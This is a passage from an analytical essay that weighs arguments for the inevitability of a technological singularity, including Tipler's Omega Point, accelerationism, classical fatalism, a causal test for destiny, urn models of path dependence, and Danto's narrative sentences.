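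The analogy between the universe and a frog's egg fails at its most important point, because a universe without ancestors would have no inherited recipe for its development. A frog's egg develops predictably because embryos whose genes produced a working frog left descendants and others did not, so the genes now carry a reliable recipe. The success of earlier frogs explains why the end seems to guide the embryo's growth.

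Smart answers that our universe may have descended from earlier ones. He draws on the physicist Lee Smolin, who proposed in the 1990s that black holes create new universes whose physical constants differ slightly from those of the universe they came from. Universes with more black holes would produce more new universes, so after many generations most universes would make many black holes.

This would be genuine selection, but for black holes rather than intelligence. Intelligence would be an adaptation only if intelligent beings increased the number of new universes, perhaps by making black holes themselves. In 2022 Alex Sicilia and colleagues estimated that the observable universe contains about 4 × 10¹⁹ black holes that formed from stars. A civilisation that made a billion more would add only one new universe for every 40 billion that those black holes produced. Selection can favour tiny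 advantages over enough generations, and a civilisation might make far more than a billion black holes. But nobody has evidence that universes reproduce, that they inherit anything or that intelligence helps them reproduce. Smart's argument also requires singularities to have occurred in earlier universes, since selection cannot favour an effect that has never happened.

*Development of the universe* (2008), a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts about a conference on Smart's idea, calls it a category error to speak of the universe evolving in the biological sense. It compares this to the alchemists' belief that the heavens mirror what happens on Earth. A commenter replied that physics does seem to be the same everywhere, since astronomers had found almost exactly the same ratio of proton mass to electron mass in a galaxy six billion light years away. That is a good reason to expect the same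 laws elsewhere, but not to expect the whole universe to behave like an organism, since nonliving things obey the same laws as living ones.

The post also mentions that stars change in a regular, predictable way. Stars are a better model for Smart because they do so without any selection among their ancestors. But astronomers know the physics of stars, and nobody has a comparable theory of technological intelligence.

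People who believe the universe has a direction disagree about what that direction is. Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread outwards through space, while Smart has argued that advanced civilisations move into ever smaller and denser places until they leave the visible universe. Both start from the same history of growing complexity, so we cannot tell from that history alone where the universe is going.

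### A final state required by physics

The physicist Frank Tipler (2012), in *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity*, argues that the known laws of physics imply that the singularity will occur, and that life of any sort can survive only if it does.

Part of his case concerns the direction of time in quantum mechanics. Write ψ₁ for the complete quantum state of the universe at one time and ψ₂ for its state at a later time. An operator *U* turns the earlier state into the later one:

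ψ₂ = *U*ψ₁

Quantum mechanics requires *U* to be "unitary", which means that a related operator, *U*†, exactly undoes its effect:

ψ₁ = *U*†ψ₂

The earlier and later states therefore each fully determine the other. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, infers that a complete list of causes acting from the past is equivalent to some complete list of "final causes", or ends. He thinks biologists were wrong to reject teleology when physicists had kept it under the name of unitarity.

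The mathematics is correct, but being able to calculate the past from a later state does not mean that the later state caused it. Astronomers can work out from the Moon's present motion that it eclipsed the sun in 585 BC, but that motion did not cause the eclipse. The equation also holds for every possible ending. If the universe ends as a cold, thin gas with nobody in it, that state determines the past just as exactly, and few people would call it the universe's purpose. Tipler accepts that past causes usually give the simpler explanation. To show that the universe has a goal, he needs a reason why it must end in one particular way.

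The science journalist Horgan (2024), in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, printed Tipler's outline of such a reason, and Chalmers summarises a similar version. Together they give these steps:

1. Black holes slowly evaporate, and one that evaporated completely would violate unitarity.
2. Nothing can violate unitarity, so the universe must end before any black hole finishes evaporating.
3. The universe can end only by collapsing into a singularity in the physicist's sense, a state of unlimited density.
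4. If event horizons, boundaries that hide some regions from others, existed at the end, the universe's entropy (roughly, its disorder) would have to fall towards zero. The second law of thermodynamics forbids this, so there can be none.
5. Only intelligent life could steer the collapse so as to remove them.
6. Carbon-based life could not survive so close to the end, so artificial intelligence must do the steering.

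Here the universe's required final state explains the past by ruling out every history that doesn't lead to it. Tipler applies this reasoning to evolution. He cites an estimate by the biologist Francisco Ayala that an intelligent species has less than one chance in 10^1,000,000 of evolving on an Earthlike planet that already has single-celled life. Even if all the matter in the visible universe formed planets like ours, Tipler says, there would be only about 10²⁸ of them, so chance alone would almost certainly produce no intelligence anywhere. But if physics requires intelligence at the end, it has to evolve somewhere, however unlikely that is by chance. If Conway Morris is right that intelligence evolves readily, its existence needs much less explanation.

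Such a powerful condition needs very good evidence, and the argument is weak from its first step. Most physicists now think that information gets out of a black hole as it evaporates. If so, evaporation does not violate unitarity and the universe need not end early. Stephen Hawking, who discovered the problem, accepted this view in 2004. Chalmers says he lacks the expertise to assess the physics, but he expects most physicists to reject both this step and the claim that the universe must collapse.

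He also pointed out that a natural intelligence not based on carbon could do the steering as well as an artificial one, and that Tipler does not show that steering requires more than human intelligence. So even if the physics were right, it might require the survival of intelligent life but not a singularity in the sense of runaway machine intelligence.

Astronomical observations don't help Tipler either. Since 1998 astronomers have had evidence that the universe's expansion is speeding up, which they attribute to "dark energy". According to Edge's *Unpublicized Implications Of Hawking Black Hole Evaporation*, Tipler's argument requires dark energy to turn off eventually. Tipler told Horgan that he had expected the acceleration to come while the universe was contracting, and called this "the worst mistake of my life". He now thinks that life in the far future will control the acceleration.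 In 2025 researchers on the DESI galaxy survey reported signs that dark energy may be weakening, but this does not imply that the universe will collapse.

Tipler proposes a test. He predicts that the radiation left over from the early universe consists mainly of a field other than ordinary light, and he says that an instrument funded by the investor Peter Thiel has repeatedly detected the expected signal. Confirmation by other physicists would support his account of how the universe began, but it would not show that anyone will control how it ends.

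Even if Tipler's argument succeeded, it would tell us little about our own future. A black hole as heavy as the sun would take about 10⁶⁷ years to evaporate, so the deadline for intelligent life to act is extremely remote. Tipler also argues that, in an accelerating universe, intelligent life must have evolved several times. Humanity could therefore die out without building an intelligent machine, and some other species could do what physics requires.

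### A future that assembles itself

The British philosopher Nick Land wrote in *Machinic Desire* (1993) that the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence, which has to assemble itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. In *Meltdown* (1994), he described the Earth as captured by a "technocapital singularity".

Taken literally, Land's claim requires backward causation, and he identifies no event that only a future machine could have caused. But his essays mix philosophy with science fiction, so a literal reading may be unfair, and they can also be read as describing feedback. Companies that automate make more money and spend some of it on better automation. Each stage prepares the next, so the process looks as though something in the future were organising it, although earlier profits are enough to explain it. On this reading, Land's singularity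 is a stable state that market economies approach, and the case for it depends on the same evidence as other arguments from competition.

Land and his circle also used the word "hyperstition" for fictions that help make themselves real. Here the cause is a present belief, which can have effects even if the predicted event never happens. In 1844, for example, some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they expected Christ to return that October.

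Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants to speed up technological progress. It kept Land's "technocapital singularity" but explains it through thermodynamics instead of his invading machine. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), two founders writing under pseudonyms, trace the origin of life to "dissipative adaptation", an idea of the physicist Jeremy England. The forum post *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes them as wanting to follow the "will of the universe", by which they mean a thermodynamic bias towards larger and smarter civilisations that are better at finding and using energy. Santiago Cortés writes in *E/acc rising* that the movement's manifesto also says the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped".

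England studies matter that an outside source keeps supplying with energy. His work builds on a known result about small changes that release heat into their surroundings. For any exact sequence of molecular movements,

probability of the sequence / probability of its reverse = exp(*Q*/*kT*)

where *Q* is the heat released, *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is a constant of nature. If *Q* is ten times *kT*, the sequence is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. Matter that absorbs energy and gives off heat can therefore settle into arrangements that it will hardly ever leave by the way it came. Under some conditions, these arrangements are unusually good at absorbing energy.

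This is ordinary forward causation, and it involves no will. The formula compares a change only with its reverse. It does not determine which of several possible changes will happen or how soon, because that also depends on the obstacles to each.

The second law also does not favour civilisations over other ways of producing heat. The Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, while humanity uses about 20 terawatts, less than 0.02% of that. Nearly all that sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on a city or a desert. Venus has also had billions of years of strong sunlight, with no sign of a civilisation. Accelerationists would have to derive the rise of technological intelligence from physics, but so far they have shown only that physics permits it.

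### The comparison with religion

Some of these writers welcome the connection with religion. Teilhard was a priest, and Tipler argued in the journal *Zygon* that religious belief should rest on experimental tests, citing Elijah's contest with the prophets of Baal. Kurzweil presents his forecasts as science, but critics find religion in them. Bringsjord and Bringsjord had accused believers in the singularity of lacking evidence, whereas these critics are more concerned with the belief's resemblance to religion.

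*Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (Sarosiek, 2025), a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, calls his vision a "secular eschatology", a doctrine of the last things without a god. Sarosiek thinks his law of accelerating returns has become more an article of faith than a description. She points to a dialogue in which a sceptic called Cassandra asks whether he expects a neural network to exceed all human abilities by 2029, and he replies, "Correct." Cassandra is there, she argues, only so that Kurzweil can neutralise her doubts. Ross (2020), in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, similarly asks whether Kurzweil's six epochs are science or a story driven by faith in a final redemption.

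In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, Carrico (2013) matches futurist hopes to the traditional attributes of God. Superintelligence corresponds to omniscience, greatly enhanced bodies and lifespans to omnipotence, and superabundance to perfect goodness. He also objects on political grounds that progress is always progress towards somebody's ends, and that people who call it destiny hide whose ends those are. They make results that depend on struggles over funding, testing, regulation and distribution look like facts of nature.

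An idea can resemble a religious one and still be true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began in a tiny, dense state, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked his theory partly because it sounded like the biblical creation. Astronomers accepted it after they found the radiation that such a beginning would have left behind. The comparison with religion also fits Kurzweil's sixth epoch much better than it fits Good's argument, which is about machines that design better machines. Chalmers observes that very few of the theological works that commentators compare with the singularity involve such machines.

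Motives affect how far to trust someone's confidence. Someone who hopes that a singularity will abolish death has a motive to believe in it whatever the evidence, and a company that sells AI may benefit if the public thinks nobody can stop one, so their certainty is weak evidence. But the strength of an argument with stated premises depends on those premises, whoever offers it.

Some critics also relied on judgements about AI that now look mistaken. Carrico thought Moore's law was no more likely to produce a superintelligent machine soon than a growing pile of sand or abacuses. Ross described Sophia, a robot whose televised conversations were mostly scripted, as the closest thing to a humanoid with general intelligence. Developers have since built far more capable systems, largely by adding computing power and data, though they also needed better algorithms.

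Bess objects to the idea of destiny on grounds that depend on neither religion nor the state of AI. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came very close to a nuclear war that could have cut short any grand sequence of historical stages ("Thesis, antithesis – poof!"). A believer in cosmic purpose could answer that intelligence would have arisen again, on Earth or elsewhere. That answer preserves the claim that the universe has a destiny, but it concedes that our own civilisation may never reach a singularity.

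## Fate, causes and open futures

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil calls evolution the purpose of life and the singularity the goal of our civilisation, but he adds that words such as "destiny" are "observations about the end result, not the basis for these predictions". He thinks economics drives the process, because machines become more intelligent through millions of small advances that each make business sense. One of his companies sold speech-recognition software, and each slightly more intelligent version sold better than the last. The previous version fetched perhaps a quarter of the price, and the company couldn't give away versions two generations old. A few competitors that fell behind went out of business.

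If destiny only describes where a process ends, nobody can appeal to it without first showing by other means where the process ends. The argument therefore depends entirely on its premises about causes: each advance is profitable, there is always another advance to make, nobody blocks the sequence, and the sequence leads to a singularity. If those premises make a singularity 80% likely, calling it our destiny does not make it more likely. The speech software supports only the premise about profit, because a company can make money from every improvement and still run out of improvements to make.

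The same essay calls the emergence of machines that vastly exceed the human brain "inevitable", so this claim must also depend on economics. Fatalists have instead tried to derive inevitability from logic alone.

### From "it will happen" to "it must happen"

Aristotle examined the best-known argument for fatalism in *On Interpretation*. Suppose one person says that there will be a sea battle tomorrow and another denies it. It seems that one of them must be right. If the first is right, it is already true today that the battle will happen, so apparently nobody can prevent it. If the second is right, apparently nobody can bring it about. Either way, the outcome is settled and there is no point in deliberating about it. The same argument can be made about a singularity in 2045, the date Kurzweil gave in his 2005 book. It seems to show, without using any facts about computers, that a singularity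 in that year is either inevitable or impossible.

The usual diagnosis is that the argument moves the word "necessarily". Write *p* for "a singularity will occur in 2045", → for "if … then" and □ for "necessarily". Two claims are then easy to confuse:

□(*p* → *p*)

*p* → □*p*

It is trivially true that, necessarily, if a singularity will occur, then it will occur. A fatalist needs the stronger claim that if a singularity will occur, then it will occur necessarily, which is not a truth of logic. Similarly, it is necessary that every widow has been married, but no widow had to marry.

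Aristotle drew a similar distinction when he wrote that a sea battle must either happen tomorrow or not happen, but that neither outcome is necessary by itself. Scholars still disagree about whether he also denied that predictions about the battle are already true or false, but the fatalist's inference fails on both readings.

A better version relies on nobody being able to change the past. If it was true in 2005 that a singularity would occur in 2045, this looks like a fact about 2005, and therefore fixed. The Greek logician Diodorus Cronus based his "Master Argument" partly on the same premise. Information Philosopher's *Necessity* describes the argument's purpose as showing that only one answer to a question about a future event can be true. Diodorus concluded that nothing is possible unless it is or will be true.

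The medieval philosopher William of Ockham pointed out that some statements are about the past only in their wording. Nobody can undo the fact that Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that a singularity would occur in 2045, but whether his prediction was correct depends on what happens in 2045. A singularity that year would make the prediction correct, but it would not happen because the prediction was correct.

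Even if an argument of this kind succeeded, it would help believers in the singularity no more than determinism does, because it works just as well for "there will never be a singularity". The same is true of necessitarianism, the view that the actual world is the only possible one. *Spinoza and Crescas on Modality* (2023) suggests that neither necessitarianism nor determinism implies the other.

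### The idle argument

People sometimes conclude that if events are fated, effort is pointless. In *On Fate*, Cicero reports an ancient argument for this, known as the idle argument. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One of these is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

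Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed that everything happens by fate, but he rejected the idle argument because some outcomes are fated together with the acts that lead to them. If the wrestler Milo is fated to wrestle at the Olympic Games, it does not follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. Likewise, a patient may be fated to recover by calling a doctor. The mistake is to infer from the fact that the patient will recover that they will recover whether or not they call one.

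Someone who says a singularity will come whether or not governments restrict AI may be making the same mistake. If one comes, it will be because people designed the machines, paid for them and allowed others to run them. *Determinism in History* makes a similar point about revolutions, which could hardly happen if nobody revolted. The entry therefore states fatalism more carefully, as the view that nothing people do beforehand can prevent the fated event. It adds that fatalists have generally claimed this only about certain events. Someone could hold that we control most of our future but that every attempt to prevent a singularity would fail. That view is coherent, but it requires evidence about what such attempts would achieve.

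Drago argues that people who call a future inevitable don't act as if they believe it. Marx thought the laws of history made a workers' revolution inevitable, yet he wrote a famous pamphlet to start one. Calvin taught that God had already chosen whom to save, yet he preached constantly. Mechanize calls full automation inevitable while advertising for engineers to help bring it about.

Chrysippus's reply gives all three a defence, because a revolution might be fated to happen through the pamphlet. But an outcome that depends on persuading people to work for it might not happen if they refuse. Mechanize has a better answer. Its engineers would make automation come sooner, and believing that automation will happen anyway is no reason not to speed it up.

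### A causal test for destiny

The claim that people cannot prevent a singularity can be stated without mentioning fate. Write *S* for a singularity and *a* for something people might do. The claim is then

*P*(*S* | do(*a*)) ≈ 1 for every feasible action *a*

In words, a singularity is almost certain whichever feasible action people take. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who used it to separate the effects of an action from what we learn by observing it. A falling barometer is a sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one. If a leading AI company gave up on superintelligence, outsiders might suspect that it had found an obstacle and lower their estimate of *S*. The formula includes only the effects of the company's withdrawal, not what outsiders would learn from it.

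An event can be very probable and still fail this test. Suppose there is a 97% chance that people will keep developing AI, which would make a singularity 99% likely, and a 3% chance that they will agree on a strict ban, which would make it 10% likely. The overall probability is 0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.10, or about 96%. Yet the ban, a feasible action, would reduce it to 10%. In this example, a singularity is likely mainly because people are unlikely to agree on a ban.

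The conditional sense of "inevitable" is also weaker than the causal claim. In *Possible Uses of Counterfactual Thought Experiments in History*, Maar (2014) calls an event inevitable in this sense if a given cause will produce it, or very probably will, unless something intervenes. Present spending on AI might make a singularity inevitable in this sense, but a singularity would be destined only if its probability stayed close to 1 even if people ended the spending.

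The result of the test also depends on whose actions count. Suppose that five teams are trying to start an intelligence explosion and each has an independent 60% chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. If one team withdraws, it is still 97%. Each team can therefore correctly say that an explosion is nearly inevitable whether or not it withdraws. But the five teams together can avoid one, because the probability falls to zero if they all withdraw and nobody replaces them.

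Philosophers call causes redundant when any one of them would have been enough. Bakaiev, in a thesis on historical necessity, follows the philosopher David Lewis in dividing such cases into overdetermination, where two snipers both hit the victim, and preemption, where one hits the victim while the other waits in reserve. The killing of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo in 1914 was closer to preemption. Six assassins were waiting for him, and Gavrilo Princip shot him only after others had failed.

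Having six assassins made Archduke Franz Ferdinand's death less dependent on any one of them, but it did not make his death inevitable. After a bomb missed him that morning, he could have left the city, and none of them would have had another chance. Similarly, a problem with the chips or methods that AI companies share could hold all of them back.

An event can be determined without meeting the causal test. The test concerns what would happen if people acted differently, whereas determinism is only the claim that the actual past fixes the actual future. *Nature and history* (Bouterse, 2016) also uses the archduke to explain the difference. Knowing that somebody tried to kill him does not tell us whether he survived. Even if our world is deterministic, that description would equally fit a world with a slightly different past in which he lived. If the First World War does not break out in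 that world, it was determined in ours but avoidable, and if it breaks out anyway, it was inevitable in a stronger sense.

Ben-Menahem's *Historical contingency* treats necessity as insensitivity to earlier conditions, which gives the same result. She sees it as an advantage of this account, among others, that historians can discuss whether human actions make a difference without first solving the problem of free will. Likewise, we can ask what would happen if the heads of AI companies acted differently, whether or not they have free will.

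Bouterse also offers a test for which alternatives to consider. An alternative is historically possible if nothing in our description of the circumstances rules it out. Caesar could not have flown across the Rubicon under his own power, given human anatomy. He also could not have worn a watch, given what we know about ancient Rome, although no law of physics prevented it. By this standard, a treaty against superintelligent machines is feasible in 2026, however unlikely governments are to sign one. Some cases will be borderline, but defenders of inevitability can't call every effective measure infeasible, because that would make their claim true by definition and uninformative.

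### Two urns

Two games with coloured balls show how an outcome can become fixed with or without resembling destiny. Both begin with one red ball and one blue ball in an urn. Many times over, a player draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another ball.

In the first game, the player always adds a ball of the colour just drawn, so whichever colour gets ahead is more likely to get further ahead. After two draws, the probability of two reds is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the probability of two blues is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After *n* draws, every number of reds from 0 to *n* has the same probability, 1/(*n* + 1). As the game continues, the share of red balls settles towards a fixed value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%.

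Once the share has settled, it is hard to change. If 70% of the balls are red after 1,000 draws, there is about a 95% chance that the long-run share will be between 67% and 73%. The 70% is largely a result of the first few draws, and nothing in the rules favours it. If the first ball drawn is red, red has a 75% chance of ending up with the larger share.

In the second game, the player adds a ball of the colour that was not drawn. Now the colour that is ahead tends to lose its lead. Suppose there are *N* balls, of which a fraction *x* is red. The average share of red after the next draw is

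- first urn: (*Nx* + *x*)/(*N* + 1) = *x*
- second urn: (*Nx* + 1 − *x*)/(*N* + 1) = *x* + (1 − 2*x*)/(*N* + 1)

On average, a draw doesn't change the share of red balls in the first urn. In the second urn, the extra term is negative if more than half the balls are red and positive if fewer than half are, so the share moves towards one half on average. The next table gives the average results when both games start with 90 red and 10 blue balls.

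| Balls in the urn | Average share of red, first urn | Average share of red, second urn |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90% |
| 200 | 90% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 50.4% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 50.0% |

Individual games vary around these averages, but in the second urn the share always approaches one half, whatever the starting mixture. Adding a handful of blue balls early on may change the result of the first game permanently, but the effect on the second game disappears.

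Both games work entirely by ordinary causes. No future state pulls the balls towards it, and the player need not want any particular result. But only the second game resembles destiny, because almost any sequence of draws leads to the same result, one half. That result is inevitable only as long as the game continues under its present rule, and the player could stop drawing or change the rule. If changing the rule is feasible, the second urn also fails the causal test.

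The first urn is a common model of path dependence, in which the outcome of a process depends on accidents along the way. For example, a technology with many users often attracts more, and may stay ahead because it got ahead early. Investment in AI may work similarly, since successful systems attract money that pays for better ones. If so, a singularity could be almost unavoidable now even though it wasn't in 1950. Bouterse similarly argues that if the history of science is contingent, the science of 2065 was much more fixed by 2015 than it had been in 1915, because many alternative paths had closed by then.

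A person who watches only one game may be unable to tell which urn is being used. A share that settles near one half could come from the second urn, which always gives that result, or from the first urn by chance. To tell them apart, the person would have to know the rule or watch many games. We can observe only one history of technology, so the present momentum of AI does not show that a singularity was inevitable from the start.

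### Whether everything possible eventually happens

Another argument for inevitability starts from the idea that everything possible happens sooner or later, which the historian Arthur Lovejoy named the principle of plenitude. Moynihan (2026) argues in *The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought* that some form of this principle was normal in the ancient world. People defined the possible as what sometimes happens, the necessary as what always happens and the impossible as what never happens. Aristotle wrote in the *Metaphysics* that one cannot truly say "this is capable of being but will not be". Because he also believed that time had no beginning, he concluded that people had already developed every art and science as far as possible, and lost it again, infinitely many times.

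If this principle were true, Vinge's claim that the singularity will happen if it can would need no support from competition. Showing that a singularity is possible would be enough to show that it will happen. But it is also possible that people will agree never to build superintelligent machines and keep that agreement for as long as humanity lasts. The principle implies that this will happen too, and the two cannot both happen in the same history.

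Aristotle himself gave an apparent counterexample in the same chapter as the sea battle. A cloak could be cut up, he wrote, but it may wear out first, and then nobody will ever cut it. Some interpreters reconcile the two passages by applying the principle only to kinds of thing. Given endless time, somebody will cut up some cloak, even if nobody cuts this one. On that reading, the principle is of little use for predicting a singularity on Earth. Humanity is a single case, like the cloak, and might never have a singularity even if some civilisation were bound to have one.

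Moynihan credits medieval theologians with separating what is possible from what happens. They wanted to say that God could have made a different world but chose not to. Around 1300, John Duns Scotus wrote that an event is contingent if its opposite could have occurred at the same moment, which allowed for possibilities that are never realised. The older view still persisted for centuries.

In 1715 the philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz tried to show by arithmetic that history must repeat itself. He supposed that a book of 100 million letters could record everything that happens in public life in a year. There are only finitely many possible books of that length, so history would eventually run out of new years. He concluded that the kings of his own time would return.

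Leibniz's argument does not show that everything possible happens. A process with a finite number of states must eventually repeat some of them if it keeps running, but it may never reach the others. A traffic light's three lamps could show eight combinations, yet it repeats the same few and never shows red and green together. The time required is also enormous, since an alphabet of 24 letters allows about 10^138,000,000 such books and the universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

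The principle is more plausible for ergodic systems, which keep returning to all their possible states. Moynihan contrasts these with systems that can enter a state and never leave it, as a species does when it becomes extinct. Human history appears to be the second kind. A civilisation that has died out cannot build anything, so some of its possibilities are lost for good. Moynihan uses "Deep Possibility" to mean the recognition that far more is possible than will ever happen. For example, a series of 300 yes-or-no decisions can go in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but only one of them happens.

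None of this refutes Vinge, who relies on competition rather than the principle of plenitude to move from "can" to "will". But it means he needs competition, or some other cause, to show that a possible event will actually happen. Unlimited time would help only if the chances of the event stayed high enough and nothing ended the attempt first.

We can roughly test whether technological civilisations always reach a singularity by looking for signs of them in the night sky. Kurzweil argued in 2001 that machine intelligence grows explosively within a couple of centuries of a civilisation's first computers, then spreads at close to the speed of light. If millions of civilisations were ahead of us, we should have noticed some. Astronomers have found none, so he concluded that there are probably no others.

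Kurzweil's conclusion assumes that civilisations at our level always go on to a singularity. Someone more confident that such civilisations are common could conclude from the same silence that most of them never have one. Either explanation fits what astronomers see, and so do two others Kurzweil mentions, that the signs have not reached us yet or that advanced civilisations are hiding. The silence therefore neither shows that singularities are avoidable nor supports the idea that they always happen.

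### What inevitability would leave to people

Some people who believe the singularity is inevitable still think that human choices matter. After claiming in 1993 that it was inevitable, Vinge added that "even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things". He hoped that people could start the singularity in a less harmful way, though he admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

The avalanche comparison is a good one. When enough snow has built up on a weak layer, many different disturbances could release it, so keeping one skier away may not prevent an avalanche. But ski patrols often use explosives to bring down much the same snow while nobody is underneath. The comparison also fits robustness better than fate, because snow sometimes settles or melts without an avalanche.

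An event can therefore be robust even though its form depends on what people do. Even if a singularity had a 99% chance of occurring under every feasible policy, the chance that it went well might be 20% under one policy and 80% under another. How robust an outcome seems depends on how one describes it. Ben-Menahem's later paper, *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning* (2016), accepts that claims about what would have happened depend on the description used, but holds that evidence can still confirm or disconfirm them. The claim that there will be a singularity needs separate evidence from the claim that there will be one that people survive.

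Barnett and colleagues write that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation "ourselves, or to wait for others to initiate it". This may be true of Mechanize, a single company with competitors, but it does not follow that humanity as a whole has no other choice. Similarly, the five teams have more power together than any one of them has alone.

Their conclusion also depends on their claim that the technology would take roughly the same form whoever built it. But one of their own examples shows how much can depend on who invents something first. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany developed jet engines independently in the late 1930s, and von Ohain's was the first to power an aircraft, in 1939. Perhaps somebody was bound to invent the jet engine around then, but with a war beginning, it mattered a great deal which country would have jet fighters first and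 how many it would have.

Timing also matters. Barnett and colleagues want to hasten automation because they expect it to bring medical cures and great wealth, an argument they treat as separate from inevitability. If a few years can matter that much, a delay of a few years could also be very valuable to someone who would use the time to make the machines safer. The two sides would then have to weigh the benefits of speed against the risks, and the inevitability of automation would not settle their disagreement. The forum essay *Human agency at stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency.

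Drago objects mainly to people using inevitability to escape blame. The excuse has some force for bystanders, since nobody is to blame for failing to prevent an event they could not have affected. It is much weaker for people who help cause the event. Other assassins were also waiting for the archduke, but few people would accept that as an excuse for Princip shooting him.

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a more controlled example. Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to force him if he hesitates. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have avoided doing it, yet he seems fully responsible. Some philosophers reply that Jones is responsible only for doing it on his own initiative, which he could have avoided. Even on that view, people are responsible for what they choose to do when somebody else would have produced the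 same outcome.

Being replaceable can still affect what a person should do. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who gets an offer to develop chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and probably work faster. Someone who cares only about consequences would advise George to accept. Williams thought this advice ignored how deeply the work conflicts with George's convictions.

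A researcher who fears superintelligence may face a similar decision about joining an AI company. Whether joining does any good depends on facts such as how much the researcher would speed up the work and whether the company would listen to a warning. Saying "it will happen anyway" settles neither question. Each researcher may be able to give that excuse truthfully, but the whole group cannot, because the work would stop if they all refused.

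## Explaining the singularity without assuming it

People often describe current work on AI as a step towards the singularity, but this assumes that a singularity will occur. Writers can also assume it by choosing past events that seem to lead to it, building runaway growth into a model, or surveying people who already expect it. An argument is circular in this sense when the only reason to accept one of its premises is a prior belief in its conclusion.

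### Steps towards an event that may not happen

In the 1960s the philosopher Arthur Danto studied what he called narrative sentences, which describe one event by referring to a later one, such as "The Thirty Years War began in 1618." Nobody could have known this in 1618, because nobody knew how long the war would last. Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows about every event as it happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it down at once. Even this Chronicler could not have recorded in 1618 that a thirty years' war had begun. Van den Akker, in *Knowledge and Narrative*, discusses another of Danto's examples. We can watch Jones plant a rose, but we can't know that he is planting a prize-winning rose until it has won.

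In a narrative sentence, a historian describes a past event in terms of a later one that has also happened. Anyone who calls the transistor a step towards the singularity uses the same form, but the later event has not happened. Kurzweil does this when he calls the singularity the next step in evolution, after cells, DNA and toolmaking. If no singularity occurs, transistors will still have made computers smaller and cheaper, but they won't have been a step towards a singularity.

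Van den Akker also distinguishes evidence for a prediction from evidence that it came true. Good reviews in 1965 might have suggested that Danto's book would become a classic, but by 1985 a new edition was evidence that it had become one. Cheaper computing is at most evidence for the prediction that a singularity will happen.

We can describe unfinished work without assuming its result. Danto noticed that "she is writing a book" can be true even if she gets stuck and no book ever appears. Haddock, in *Danto's Dialectic*, considers this one of Danto's neglected contributions. Similarly, "companies are trying to build superintelligence" can be true today whether or not they succeed, so it doesn't support the claim that they must.

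Danto wanted to show that nobody can know future history. Haddock thinks the best version of Danto's argument rules out only knowledge of events that people could easily change. A belief about such an event could easily have been false, so it is not knowledge even if it turns out to be true. Someone who claims to know that a singularity will occur must therefore show that people could not easily prevent it.

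*What did Danto show?* argues that the problem is not limited to history. When an animal population splits, biologists can't tell until many generations later whether a new species has begun. But they can still study what keeps the two groups apart and estimate how likely the groups are to diverge. Similarly, researchers can study machines that help design machines without assuming what those machines will lead to.

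### Chosen milestones and built-in growth

Like his six epochs, Kurzweil's milestones follow only the lineage that led to people. They include the first cells, the Cambrian explosion (a burst of new animal body plans), *Homo sapiens*, fire and the wheel. Someone tracing the ancestry of a modern beetle would choose different events after the first few and might find no acceleration.

Hindsight can even create acceleration where there was none. Suppose that important events have always happened at a constant rate, but that the author of a list is less likely to include older ones. If the chance of including an event from *x* years ago is proportional to 1/*x*, then

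listed events per year = *k*/*x*

where *k* is a constant. This is almost exactly the form of the curve that Korotayev fitted to his milestones. With *k* = 2, the list has between four and five events from 10 to 100 years ago, the same number from 100 to 1,000 years ago, and so on. The intervals seem to shrink towards zero at the date when the author made the list.

This does not show that the acceleration is an illusion, since the world's population and economic output really did grow faster and faster for centuries. But it suggests a test using lists of milestones compiled in 1900 and 2000. Both lists should point to roughly the same singularity date if the milestones reflect real acceleration, but the 2000 list should point to a date about a century later if they reflect hindsight.

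Kurzweil's growth model raises a similar worry, because its assumptions about knowledge and spending already contain the acceleration. This alone does not make the model circular, since the premises of any valid deduction contain its conclusion. Newton's laws contain the orbits of the planets in that sense, but physicists can also test those laws on pendulums and falling stones. Kurzweil likewise needs evidence for his assumptions that does not come from the curve he wants to explain. Bloom, Jones and their colleagues provide evidence of this kind, but the fall in research productivity they measured counts against his assumptions.

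### Fisher and Severini's two camps

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists, have written the most detailed study of such hidden assumptions. They examine the dispute over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at a wide range of tasks, will transform society. They call people who expect this "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics", and divide each camp by how much its members claim to know.

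| | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | The transformation is inevitable (Vinge, Kurzweil, Suleyman) | The transformation is likely (Bostrom) |
| Skeptics | Nobody can usefully predict technology so far ahead (the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden) | Such predictions are possible, but the transformationalists use the wrong models (Modis) |

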